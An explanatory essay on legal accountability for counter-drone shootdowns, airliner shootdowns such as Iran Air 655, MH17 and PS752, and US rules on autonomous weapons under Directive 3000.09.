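A perfect classifier would have prevented only the balloon mistake. At Fort Hancock, soldiers correctly identified the object as a drone but did not recognise it as CBP's, much as the USS Gettysburg's crew failed to recognise a friendly jet. A shared flight schedule, or a coded signal from the drone that soldiers could read, would have helped more than a better camera. The agencies have not disclosed whether CBP's drone was broadcasting its identity or anyone telephoned CBP before firing.

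No independent investigator has published an account of either shot. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, declined to look into the events in El Paso because there had been no accident, according to *NTSB Chair Blasts FAA, Pentagon Over El Paso Shutdown* (Thomas, 2026). Senator Tammy Duckworth called for a joint investigation by three departments' inspectors general. In June a New Mexico congressman was still trying to make the Pentagon report on its part in the closure, according to *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport* (Lopez, 2026).

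### Who may shoot under American law

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one is normally a crime. Section 130i of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in the defence act for 2017, makes an exception for the military. It lets Pentagon personnel track, jam, seize or destroy a drone that threatens certain military facilities and assets. The Pentagon must coordinate with the FAA if doing so could affect aviation safety.

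Ditlevson told the senators that coordination does not mean approval, and the wording of the law supports him. Senator Jack Reed answered that the coordination had failed if the FAA had to close a city's airspace. Both can be right. Since the law gives the FAA no veto over a shootdown, its strongest remaining power is to close the airspace, as Bedford did.

Section 130i, on which the Pentagon relies, does not clearly cover the El Paso incident, in which border agents reportedly fired the laser. The section authorises military personnel and the Pentagon's own civilian staff. Homeland Security has a separate statute, which requires it to coordinate with the FAA, and borrowing a laser from the Pentagon does not give its agents the Pentagon's legal authority. Keeping track of who may shoot down drones will get harder, because in December 2025 Congress extended the power to some state and local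 police, provided they have training.

### The memorandum on faster approvals

Hegseth wants counter-drone systems in use sooner. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the latest version of his memorandum, dated 5 November 2026, updates directions from late September. A Pentagon release reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer sets out the main deadlines. Lawyers should generally finish required weapons reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. If an approving office has not acted on a request within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. The Pentagon's AI chief also had 30 days to create a single process that cuts approval times for tested systems from months to days or weeks.

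There is a good argument that repeating the same safety test for every base would be wasteful. Unknown drones have appeared over military bases, including Fort McNair in Washington, some reportedly in coordinated swarms. If a commander has to wait six months for permission to use a tested jammer, the base is exposed for that time. Officials also counted more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the Mexican border in the second half of 2024, or nearly 150 a day.

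But the memorandum makes refusal harder than approval, which gives a careful reviewer who still has questions a reason to approve. An office that turns down a request must explain its reasons in writing to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon body that coordinates counter-drone work, and must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Neither account of the memorandum mentions a matching requirement to record the risk of action, such as an airliner losing satellite navigation near a jammer.

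The shortcut for weapons safety reviews also needs care when a system uses machine learning. The military services are not allowed to repeat a review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. A supplier might retrain a classifier to catch more small drones but also make it mislabel more balloons. The Pentagon should count such retraining as a material change, even if the laser and radar stay the same.

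The memorandum leaves the procedures under section 130i unchanged. It speeds up decisions about whether a unit may have a weapon but barely addresses the decision to fire it. In both February cases, the problem was either the decision to fire or what one agency had told another beforehand, and a ten-day legal review would not have revealed CBP's flight plan.

### What slower review achieved

After the February closures, the Pentagon and the FAA agreed to test the laser together in New Mexico (Ding, 2026, *Pentagon and FAA agree to conduct anti-drone laser tests in New Mexico*). On 25 and 26 August, soldiers used a laser to bring down three drones in the Rio Grande Valley. Officials did not at first say whether the drones were over the United States or Mexico (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*).

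By 7 September the count was 11 drones, and military officials claimed a 75 per cent fall in drone activity there, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* (2026). Two weeks is too short a period to attribute much of that fall to the laser, since smugglers may have moved elsewhere along the border. The officials also said they now coordinated regularly with the FAA. The military could therefore shoot down drones while working with the regulator, although this arrangement took six months to reach.

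On 9 November five departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, signed an agreement on testing and using counter-drone equipment. They did not publish the text, according to DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026). Both that article and MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety* report that the FAA will assess proposed systems, recommend safeguards and restrict airspace if it thinks more protection is needed. Neither summary mentions a power for the FAA to forbid a shot, so a future dispute could close an airport again.

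### Homeland Security's power to waive its AI rules

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) revised its AI rules, Directive 139-08, in 2026. The department's chief AI officer may now waive any requirement in them, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS", according to MeriTalk. The officer must consult others and record the reasons, and cannot override laws, regulations or government-wide policy.

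The directive still bans relying on AI output alone for arrests, searches and seizures, but shooting down a drone may not count as a seizure. The directive also requires human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as safety. If an agent near an airport fires mainly because a screen labels an object a drone, the classifier would seem to count as high-impact. If the agent also looked through binoculars, the department could argue that the label was only one input among several.

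No public evidence shows that software mislabelled the El Paso balloon or that the department has used a waiver for counter-drone work. Publishing each waiver, with secret details removed, would at least let Congress see whether any had been used for that work.

### Poland and Germany

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down three or four, and Warsaw's main airport closed for several hours. Identification was easier than in Texas because radar crews were already tracking the air attack that the drones came from. The defence also endangered people on the ground. A Polish minister later said that the object that wrecked a house in the village of Wyryki was most likely a missile from a Polish jet. Nobody was hurt, and the prime minister, Donald Tusk, blamed Russia for sending the drones.

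Many of the drones were cheap decoys, while the kind of air-to-air missile the jets carried costs around a million dollars. Cheaper interceptors might also do less damage when they miss. Holding fire over a village is also an option, but only if someone can tell a decoy from a drone with a warhead.

Germany has had more difficulty deciding who may shoot. A 2005 law let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner that the hijackers meant to use as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in 2006, partly because it found that killing innocent passengers to save people on the ground treats the passengers as mere objects and violates their dignity. The court said this objection did not apply to an aircraft carrying no one or only the attackers.

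The court's other objection does apply to drones. Germany's constitution restricts what soldiers may do at home, and in 2006 the court held that it did not let them use military weapons to help the police in a disaster. In 2012 the full court allowed such use, but only in exceptional situations of catastrophic scale. A drone carrying explosives towards a full stadium might qualify, but one filming a power station almost certainly would not.

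In November 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to let the armed forces use weapons against drones to prevent an especially serious accident. The bill is consistent with the 2006 ruling on dignity as long as the target is a drone. If soldiers mistake a light aircraft for a drone and shoot it down, they kill people the ruling protects. International law also restricts the use of weapons against civil aircraft. The case for a camera check before firing is therefore at least as strong in Germany as in Texas.

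In 2013 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that only the whole federal cabinet may order in the armed forces when a disaster affects more than one state, even in an emergency. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in three minutes, and ministers could not meet in that time. They would have to set the conditions for firing beforehand and leave an officer to judge whether the object on the screen meets those conditions.

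## Who has answered for airliners shot down

Air defence crews shot down three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, apparently mistaking them for military targets, and killed 764 people. The United States has paid the families of most victims of the first shootdown, and courts have convicted 13 people over the other two. The American, Russian and Iranian governments all deny legal liability.

### The settlement over Iran Air Flight 655

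After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Iran complained to ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation. ICAO's governing Council, made up of member states' representatives, deplored the shootdown in March 1989 but did not find that the United States had broken the law. Two months later Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states. Iran relied on the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, and on the 1971 Montreal Convention, which obliges states to prevent and punish attacks on civil aircraft.

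The United States contested the Court's jurisdiction, and the two governments settled in February 1996 before the judges ruled on anything. The United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of 248 Iranian victims, with $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each of the others. The payment was part of a $131.8 million package that also settled unrelated banking claims. The United States expressed deep regret and called the payment *ex gratia*, meaning voluntary and made without admitting liability.

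The settlement spared the families a longer wait, but it left the Court with no chance to decide whether an honest misidentification excuses a government. Thirty years later, Iran, which brought that case, is defending itself over an airliner that its own forces shot down.

Some relatives had also sued in an American court, naming the US government and the companies that built Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. American law bars suits against the government over combat activities in wartime, and the judges held that the same policy protected the manufacturers. Inside the Navy, the only formal criticism was the censure that the Secretary of Defense had withdrawn, and the captain later received a medal for his time in command.

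### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American bases in Iraq and put its air defences on alert for retaliation, but left its civil airspace open. Shortly after 6 a.m., a Revolutionary Guard crew fired two short-range Tor missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran denied responsibility for three days before admitting that its forces had shot the plane down.

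Iran's accident investigators reported in March 2021 that the missile unit had recently moved and its crew had not realigned the system properly. The system's north reference was off by more than 100 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report a target to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through, and he fired without permission. Iran's government likewise says in its application to the ICJ, published as *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2025), that its forces misidentified the aircraft and fired without the authorisation that regulations required.

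In April 2023 an Iranian military court sentenced a commander and nine other members of the armed forces to prison over the downing of a Ukrainian airliner. The commander reportedly received at least ten years and the others one to three. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom, all of which lost citizens, called the proceedings "sham trials", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Canada-led Group Denounces ‘Sham Trials’ of Iranian Troops in Ukraine Jet Downing*. The victims' families object that the court convicted only lower-ranking personnel. By Iran's own account, one operator broke the rules, but someone more senior had kept airliners flying past missile crews who expected an attack.

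The four governments have two cases against Iran. They filed the first at the ICJ in July 2023 under the Montreal Convention, after failing to agree on arbitration. The governments accuse Iran of failing to prevent, punish or impartially investigate an offence against civil aviation, according to *The Case Timeline*, a chronology by the victims' families at PS752 Justice. The treaty covers people who destroy an aircraft "unlawfully and intentionally", so the judges may have to decide whether that includes a crew that meant to destroy a hostile target. The ICJ announced in *Aerial Incident of 8 January 2020* (2025) that Iran had raised preliminary objections on 16 January 2025. The objections suspended the main argument.

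The second case began at the ICAO Council in January 2024 and concerns the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft. Iran objected that the four governments had never negotiated in good faith, because they demanded that it first admit a breach. It also said the United Kingdom had not proved that any Britons were aboard, though Interfax-Ukraine counts four. In March 2025 the Council rejected Iran's objections by 21 votes to 4, with 8 abstentions. Iran's appeal to the ICJ paused the ICAO case, and the four governments filed their written reply in March 2026. By late 2026 the ICJ had apparently not ruled on Iran's objections in either case.

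Iran's complaint about negotiations has some merit, and Brazil's delegate made the same point in a dissent. Iran's complaints about the Council's procedure are less likely to succeed. Iran says the members voted without asking a question or deliberating, and that someone rewrote part of the reasons afterwards. But in 1972 and 2020 the ICJ upheld Council decisions on jurisdiction despite similar complaints, because it could decide the legal point for itself.

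Families have also sued in Canada, where foreign states are normally immune from lawsuits but Parliament has made an exception for listed supporters of terrorism, including Iran. In May 2021 an Ontario judge found that the attack was intentional and an act of terrorism, and in January 2022 the court awarded several families C$107 million. A month after the first ruling, a Canadian government forensic team blamed Iran's civilian and military authorities for the disaster but reported no evidence of premeditation. The team's finding is probably closer to the truth, because Iran took no part in the court case, which left the evidence uncontested, and the families could win only by proving terrorism.

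The airline may be the defendant most likely to pay. Ontario courts held in 2024, and again on appeal in 2025, that Ukraine International had not shown it was free of negligence in letting the flight leave. This failure removes the cap on what the airline owes under the 1999 convention on airline liability.

### Malaysia Airlines Flight 17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people aboard, 196 of them Dutch. Russian-backed separatists were fighting Ukrainian forces there and had recently shot down several military aircraft. Dutch-led investigators traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade.

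In November 2022 a court in The Hague convicted two Russians, Igor Girkin and Sergey Dubinsky, and a Ukrainian, Leonid Kharchenko, of murder and of causing the crash of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17. It sentenced them in their absence to life in prison and ordered them to pay the victims' relatives more than €16 million. It acquitted a fourth man, Oleg Pulatov, for lack of evidence that he was involved. None of the three has served any of the Dutch sentence, though a Russian court jailed Girkin for extremism in 2024.

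The convicted men did not fire the missile, and investigators have never publicly identified the crew. The court held the men responsible for obtaining and deploying the launcher. The judges thought the crew had probably mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but it was enough for a conviction that the defendants meant to bring down an aircraft and kill the people in it. Soldiers in a lawful armed force may kill enemy soldiers in war without committing murder, but the judges found that the separatists had no such privilege, so shooting down a Ukrainian military plane would also have been murder.

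Two international bodies found against Russia in 2025 over the downing of Flight MH17. In May the ICAO Council voted that Russia had broken the ban on using weapons against civil aircraft, in a case that Australia and the Netherlands had begun three years earlier. In July the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for violating the right to life, regardless of whether separatists or Russian soldiers had fired the missile. The judges accepted that the crew had probably made a mistake, but found that nobody had taken proper precautions to verify the target.

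Russia denies involvement, left the ICAO case in 2024 and recognises neither decision, according to Коммерсантъ's *МИД России*. It appealed to the ICJ in September 2025 and filed its main written argument on 29 June 2026. At a briefing that TASS reported in *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman complained that the Council's members represent governments and are not independent judges. They do represent governments, but the right to appeal partly makes up for this. She also said that Ukraine should have closed its airspace. Dutch safety investigators found in 2015 that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close it, but leaving the route open does not excuse whoever fired. The appeal was still under way in November 2026, according to ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

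Collecting money from Russia is another problem. In September 2026 the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, the human rights court's parent organisation, backed proposals to secure payment of the court's awards against Russia (*Opening the Door to Collective Enforcement*, EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

### Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention

The treaty rule in both ICAO cases is Article 3 bis. States adopted it in May 1984, eight months after a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 and killed 269 people. It took effect in 1998, so it was not in force when the Vincennes fired. However, many lawyers think it restated an older customary rule.

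Under the article, every state must "refrain from resorting to the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". If a state intercepts a civil aircraft, it must not endanger the people aboard. It may order an aircraft to land if the aircraft is flying over its territory without permission, but it is not entitled to shoot if the pilot keeps going. The article leaves states' rights under the UN Charter intact, including self-defence, so a government could argue that it may shoot at an airliner that hijackers are about to crash into a city.

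Any affected member state can bring a claim, but it must try to negotiate first. The Council then decides the case, and the parties cannot vote. The loser has 60 days to appeal to the ICJ or a tribunal the parties agree on.

How the article treats mistakes is disputed. On a strict reading, a state breaks it by shooting at an aircraft that is in fact civil, whatever the crew that fired believed. In support of this reading, the text does not mention intent, and the state controls the missiles. A government could reply that "resorting to" weapons against civil aircraft implies a choice, and that a crew firing at what it takes for a missile has not chosen to attack a civil aircraft. An intermediate reading would excuse only reasonable mistakes.

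Iran would have trouble defending itself even on the intermediate reading, because its system was misaligned, the operator fired without permission and the airport was open. The outcome is less certain for the Vincennes because its crew was in a gunfight, although the ship's own consoles showed the aircraft climbing. The Chicago Convention also preserves states' freedom of action in war, so a government could argue that the law of armed conflict should decide such cases. That law requires forces to verify their targets, but a mistaken belief about a target does not always violate it.

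### Five routes to accountability

The three shootdowns led to claims or proceedings of several kinds.

| Route | What someone must prove | Who can bring it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The conduct is attributable to the state and broke one of its international obligations | An affected state, before a body whose jurisdiction the accused state has accepted | Flight 655 settled; Flight 752 pending; findings against Russia over MH17, one under appeal |
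| Individual crime | The accused committed the act, or took part in it, with the state of mind the offence requires | A prosecutor with jurisdiction | Three convictions in The Hague, ten in Iran |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates under the commander's effective control committed a crime; the commander knew or should have known and failed to prevent or punish it | The same prosecutors | No known conviction |
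| Civil damages | Harm, its cause and usually fault; the defendant must also lack immunity | Victims' families | American suits dismissed; awards against Iran and the three men convicted over MH17 |
| Military discipline | A breach of orders or duty, for which negligence can be enough | The person's own superiors | One censure after Flight 655, later withdrawn |

A finding on state liability, criminal guilt or military discipline does not settle the others. A state can owe reparation even if none of its soldiers committed a crime, and a soldier can break an order without making the state liable to anyone.

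The International Criminal Court can also prosecute individuals. In 2022 the families of Flight 752 asked its prosecutor to examine the case, but the prosecutor has not announced an investigation. Iran is not a member, so the families' best argument on jurisdiction is that the aircraft was registered in Ukraine, which had accepted the court's authority.

### If a classifier had labelled the airliner hostile

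Suppose the crew that shot down Flight 752 had had a properly aligned radar and a learned classifier, and everything else had been the same. The classifier labels the climbing Boeing a cruise missile, with 94 per cent confidence. The operator has ten seconds to decide, accepts the label and fires.

Attribution to the state would remain simple for a military unit. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) note in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, a paper on autonomous cyber weapons, that the unit's acts still count as the state's. Attribution is harder for an armed group with foreign backing. The usual test is whether the state had effective control of the specific operation, and the ICJ once held that even financing a group, equipping it and selecting its targets were not enough.

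Whether the state broke the law would depend on how judges read Article 3 bis. On the strict reading, even a reasonable mistake is no excuse, so the classifier is irrelevant. If reasonable mistakes are an excuse, judges would look beyond the operator's ten seconds to whether the air force had spent the months before testing the software on aircraft leaving a nearby airport and comparing the label with the published flight schedule. A government that had done neither could hardly call its reliance on the software reasonable, while one with good tests and an independent check might escape liability for the deaths.

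The change would do little to help families in civil court, because immunity protects a foreign state whether its crew acted on instinct or on what a screen showed. In November 2026, relatives of the pupils killed at Minab brought a claim against the United States in Tehran, and an expert told the judges that AI does not relieve people of the duty to verify targets, according to Tehran Times' *Tehran court opens hearing into Minab school bombing lawsuit against US*. The defendants did not appear, just as Iran had not in Ontario, so no one contested the argument and any award will be hard to collect.

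Military discipline would be harder to apply. An operator who fired without permission would still be breaking orders. But if the rules allowed the operator to fire on the label, and instructors had taught crews to trust it, punishing the operator would mean punishing someone for following the rules and their training. The officers who wrote the rules would have more to explain, but their superiors would have to bring the case and may have approved the rules themselves.

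In a criminal trial, the operator would say that he believed he was shooting at a missile. Under the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, a mistake of fact is a defence if it removes the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. Directing an attack at civilians is a crime only if it is intentional, so an operator who honestly believed the software's label would probably be acquitted of that charge. National prosecutors could still consider manslaughter. The Dutch judges' reasoning would apply to a fighter without combatant privilege who relied on the same software, but not to this operator, because he belongs to a regular armed force.

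If the operator had committed no crime, the commander would escape command responsibility too, because a classifier is not a subordinate.

### Whether anyone would have the required intent

Some lawyers conclude that such a case leaves an accountability gap. The operator lacked intent, and so did the commander, who expected the system to work. The programmers did not know about the flight, and software cannot form intent.

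In 2016, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could cause a serious violation of the law of war without anyone having acted wilfully, and that the state using it should then be liable without proof of intent. She called these violations "war torts", by analogy with the civil wrongs for which companies pay when a dangerous product or activity hurts someone. Her original proposal covered autonomous weapons, so it might not include cases where an operator accepts a system's label for an aircraft. She has since argued for a scheme covering civilian harm in war more generally.

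Critics of the gap argument say existing law already covers most cases. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, argued in 2013 that a person can be responsible for an autonomous weapon without controlling each engagement, because people decide whether to deploy it and on what terms. If a commander sends a system somewhere it is unsuited for, prosecutors can charge the commander directly for that decision, without relying on command responsibility.

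Recklessness, the mental element in the UN mission's findings on Minab, could also fill part of the gap. Suppose tests show that the classifier mislabels one airliner in 2,000 as a missile. If 400 airliners a day pass the battery, the classifier will produce a false missile label about every five days on average, and the chance of at least one in two weeks is about 94 per cent, even though it sounds reliable to an operator looking at a single contact. A commander who knows these figures and orders crews to fire on the label alone has accepted that the crews will probably shoot down an airliner.

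That argument has two weaknesses. First, lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) note in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for some unlawful attacks, but the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Second, to meet that standard, a prosecutor would have to argue that near-certainty over two weeks amounts to knowing what will happen in the ordinary course of events, and no court has tested that argument in a case involving a classifier.

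The other weakness is that recklessness depends on awareness. If nobody ran the test, the commander did not know the rate and was at most negligent. An officer worried about prosecution would have a reason not to ask about the rate.

Command responsibility is a limited remedy for wilful ignorance. It requires an underlying crime, and Malik and colleagues show that courts have interpreted the required knowledge narrowly. In the *Blaškić* case, the appeals judges of the Yugoslav tribunal rejected a negligence standard. A superior needed information that put him on notice of offences, and knowledge of just any risk was not enough. The Rome Statute is broader because it also covers military commanders who "should have known", but a commander may have no warning before a new system's first mistake. A commander who left the same orders in place after the system first mislabelled an airliner would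 have a much weaker defence.

State responsibility is the best of the replies, because it does not generally depend on anyone's guilty mind. But Bo and colleagues point out that it can be hard to show that an unintended harmful incident was a breach. If the law of armed conflict excuses a reasonable mistake, a state that relied sensibly on a well-tested classifier may owe nothing for the passengers' deaths. Crootof's proposal would help most in such cases. For civil aircraft, the strict reading of Article 3 bis would achieve much the same result without a new treaty.

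Strict liability also removes the incentive to avoid testing, since a state that must pay either way gains from knowing how often its software is wrong. The main objections are practical. A rich state might treat the payments as a cost of war, and states that resist the jurisdiction of existing courts are unlikely to create a stronger court. Payments from a treasury also do not punish a commander who knew the risk. The accountability gap therefore seems narrower than the strongest versions of the argument suggest, but it still seems to exist for individuals when nobody tested the system and for states when their mistake was reasonable.

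### What developers, testers and procurement officials could owe

The people best able to prevent a system from mislabeling an airliner may have worked on it years before the airliner was shot down. If they were soldiers or civil servants, their conduct counts as the state's, and carelessly buying the system could be part of the state's breach. A private company's work normally does not count as the state's unless the state directed it or gave the company governmental authority.

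Criminal liability would be rare. Someone who trains a classifier to label airliners as military targets, knowing that a crew will rely on it, could be an accomplice to murder, but an engineer who makes an ordinary mistake could not. Bo and colleagues consider it unclear when the acts of developers, or of those who acquire a weapon, would amount to taking part in a war crime. War crimes also require a connection to an armed conflict, and the engineer may have finished the work in peacetime.

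Developers could have much more specific professional duties, such as telling the buyer which aircraft the training data contained and which it lacked, what errors are known, and which updates change the software's behaviour. If the training data included no airliners climbing out of an airport, the developer should tell the crew so in the manual.

A tester could have a duty to report how the system performs in the conditions where crews will use it. For an air-defence battery near Tehran, those conditions include departing airliners, failed transponders and a misaligned radar. The tester should report the false-alarm rate both per airliner and per day, because a single accuracy figure does not show how the two differ. Concealing a bad result could be fraud under national law, even if nobody fires the weapon.

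Procurement officials decide whether to pay for those tests, and could be required to explain in writing why they bought a system without them. They can also insist on a legal review of the weapon, which a 1977 treaty requires of its members, and on a contract that gives investigators access to the software. An official who buys a classifier tested only over open sea should tell the units that receive it about that limit. If an officer then places it beside an airport, that officer is responsible for ignoring the limit.

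These duties are hard to enforce. *Koohi* suggests that American courts would reject a family's product liability claim over a shootdown in combat, so the government that bought the weapon may be the only party able to hold the supplier to its promises. It could do so through penalties in the contract, but it would have to admit that its weapon had failed.

### The records a court would need

The records have to show what the aircraft was doing, how the software interpreted it and what the operator could see.

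| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Raw radar, camera and transponder data | Whether anyone could have recognised an airliner |
| The exact model version, settings and alignment | Whether the same software gives the same label again, and whether an untested update caused it |
| The operator's screen, with the label, the confidence shown and any warning | Whether the operator had a reason to doubt |
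| Times of detection, label, approval and launch | How long each person had to decide |
| Voice and message logs, with the approver's identity | Who approved the shot, or whether permission never arrived |
| Test reports and earlier false alarms | Who already knew about the risk |

With the first two, investigators could rerun the encounter with the alignment corrected or the transponder signal removed, and see whether the label changes. Nobody could replay the coordinator's misreading on the Vincennes in this way. But a rerun works only if the air force has kept the old version of the model, which a routine update might overwrite.

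An airliner's recorders can help establish what happened aboard, but they cannot replace the missile battery's data because they don't show what the operator saw. Iran waited six months to send Flight 752's recorders to France for reading, and both had stopped about 19 seconds after the first missile struck. For MH17, prosecutors used intercepted calls and pictures of the launcher on the road to help show who had moved it. Without the launcher crew's records, the judges could only infer what the crew thought it was shooting at.

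In both cases, the state suspected of shooting down the airliner also held the best evidence. International rules normally give the investigation of a crash to the country where it happened, so Iran investigated its own forces' shootdown of Flight 752. The victims' families campaigned for a reform on conflicts of interest in accident investigations, which the ICAO Council has since adopted, but it takes effect only in November 2028.

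Judges in disputes between states can partly make up for missing records. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that a state may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when its opponent controls the territory where the proof lies. A criminal court has less freedom to draw such inferences, because a government's refusal to hand over a log is not evidence against the operator on trial.

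## The US directive on autonomy in weapons and its revision

Directive 3000.09 sets out how the American armed forces must test weapons that choose their own targets and who must approve them. Ashton Carter, then the deputy defence secretary, issued it in November 2012, and the current version dates from January 2023. In June 2026 President Trump ordered another revision within 90 days, but by early December the Pentagon had apparently not published one.

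The original directive aimed to reduce the frequency and harm of failures that could cause "unintended engagements," the Federation of American Scientists reported in 2012. An unintended engagement is an attack on someone or something that the commander did not mean to hit. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added ethical principles, a flowchart and an advisory working group, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. The directive is an internal order, so the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, and it gives the victims of a mistaken attack no right to sue.

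### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon as semi-autonomous only if an operator selects its targets. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flotilla of enemy vessels, instead of each target. A type of vessel does not count as a specific group, so a weapon that may attack any missile boat it finds is autonomous.

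A missile that locks on only after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if its crew uses tactics that maximize the chance that only the selected target is in view when the missile's seeker switches on. This is much easier in open ocean than in a strait full of tankers.

The 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon referred to a "human operator", while the 2023 version refers only to "an operator". This changes little, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

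The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand. It also leaves out unarmed platforms and any system that is not a weapon.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Many people believe the directive requires a human in the loop, and the Pentagon has encouraged that belief. In June 2026 a department official said that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

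The directive contains no such requirement. It requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, and sets out how officials may approve weapons that attack without further human input. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that human judgment means human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. Michael Horowitz, the official who worked on the 2023 revision and co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiments, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

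A commander could therefore study the traffic in an area, conclude that only enemy vessels are likely to be there, and send in an armed boat for two hours. Nobody would approve its individual shots, but the commander might still have exercised an appropriate level of judgment. The official's claim also misdescribes practice, because a Phalanx gun in automatic mode fires without waiting for approval.

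In a 2018 paper that the primer quotes, the US government defends "appropriate" as a flexible term. Some flexibility makes sense, since a rule that suits a ship's last line of defense, such as a gun, would be far too loose for a weapon that searches a fishing ground. But because the directive sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum number of targets per operator, an operator with ten seconds and a label on a screen might meet the standard, and it is hard to say what would breach it.

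### Testing and limits on time and area

The testing rules require a weapon to work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. It must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intends. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status and switch its functions on and off.

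A boat that has lost its link cannot request input, so it would have to break off the engagement when its time ran out. But the directive does not cap the time or the area. The jammed patrol boat in the earlier example, with four hours' authority to fire, would satisfy this clause if its commander had intended four hours.

The directive also gives no maximum error rate. Developers must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. Even a modest standard takes many trials to demonstrate. If a weapon makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be about 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that it attacks the wrong vessel in fewer than one encounter in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 trials without a mistake, or 150 days at 20 trials a day. Simulation can supply many of these trials,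 provided the simulated vessels, such as fishing boats, behave like real ones.

NOTUS reported that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. The directive does require testers to check that a weapon's AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it, and to retest the software after changes. It leaves the test methods and pass marks to other officials.

### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

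An autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of approval. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before it enters operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition. Prototypes also need this second approval before operational use.

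In the first round, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that the program has planned realistic tests, and that lawyers have made a preliminary assessment. In the second, they look for test results, adequate training, a finished legal review and a way to notice when changes in the weapon's surroundings or data could make it fail.

The directive requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. It sets no threshold for a substantial change, so if engineers retrain a classifier every month, someone has to decide when the accumulated changes require a new review.

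Some weapons skip the senior review, though they still need testing and a legal review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.
- Autonomous weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks, with an operator supervising.
- Autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed craft, also with an operator supervising.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

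The exemptions for supervised defence cover only weapons that target equipment, so a gun that picks out individual people would not qualify. But an attacking speedboat probably counts as equipment even with people aboard. The exemption for defending uncrewed craft is also worded more broadly than the one for crewed ships, because it does not mention sudden or massed attacks. A program could therefore put a supervised automatic gun on a surveillance boat without senior review.

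The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the separate duties to test the weapon and use it lawfully.

### A ship's gun and an uncrewed boat

The table applies these rules to a Phalanx gun and to an uncrewed boat in different configurations.

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode on a crewed ship | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | No, because it defends the ship against sudden attacks |
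| Boat that only reports contacts | Outside the directive, because it is unarmed | No |
| Armed boat that fires only at vessels an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | No, if it has no autonomous mode |
| Armed boat that may attack any vessel of a certain class when its link fails | Autonomous, with nobody supervising | Yes, before development and again before operational use |

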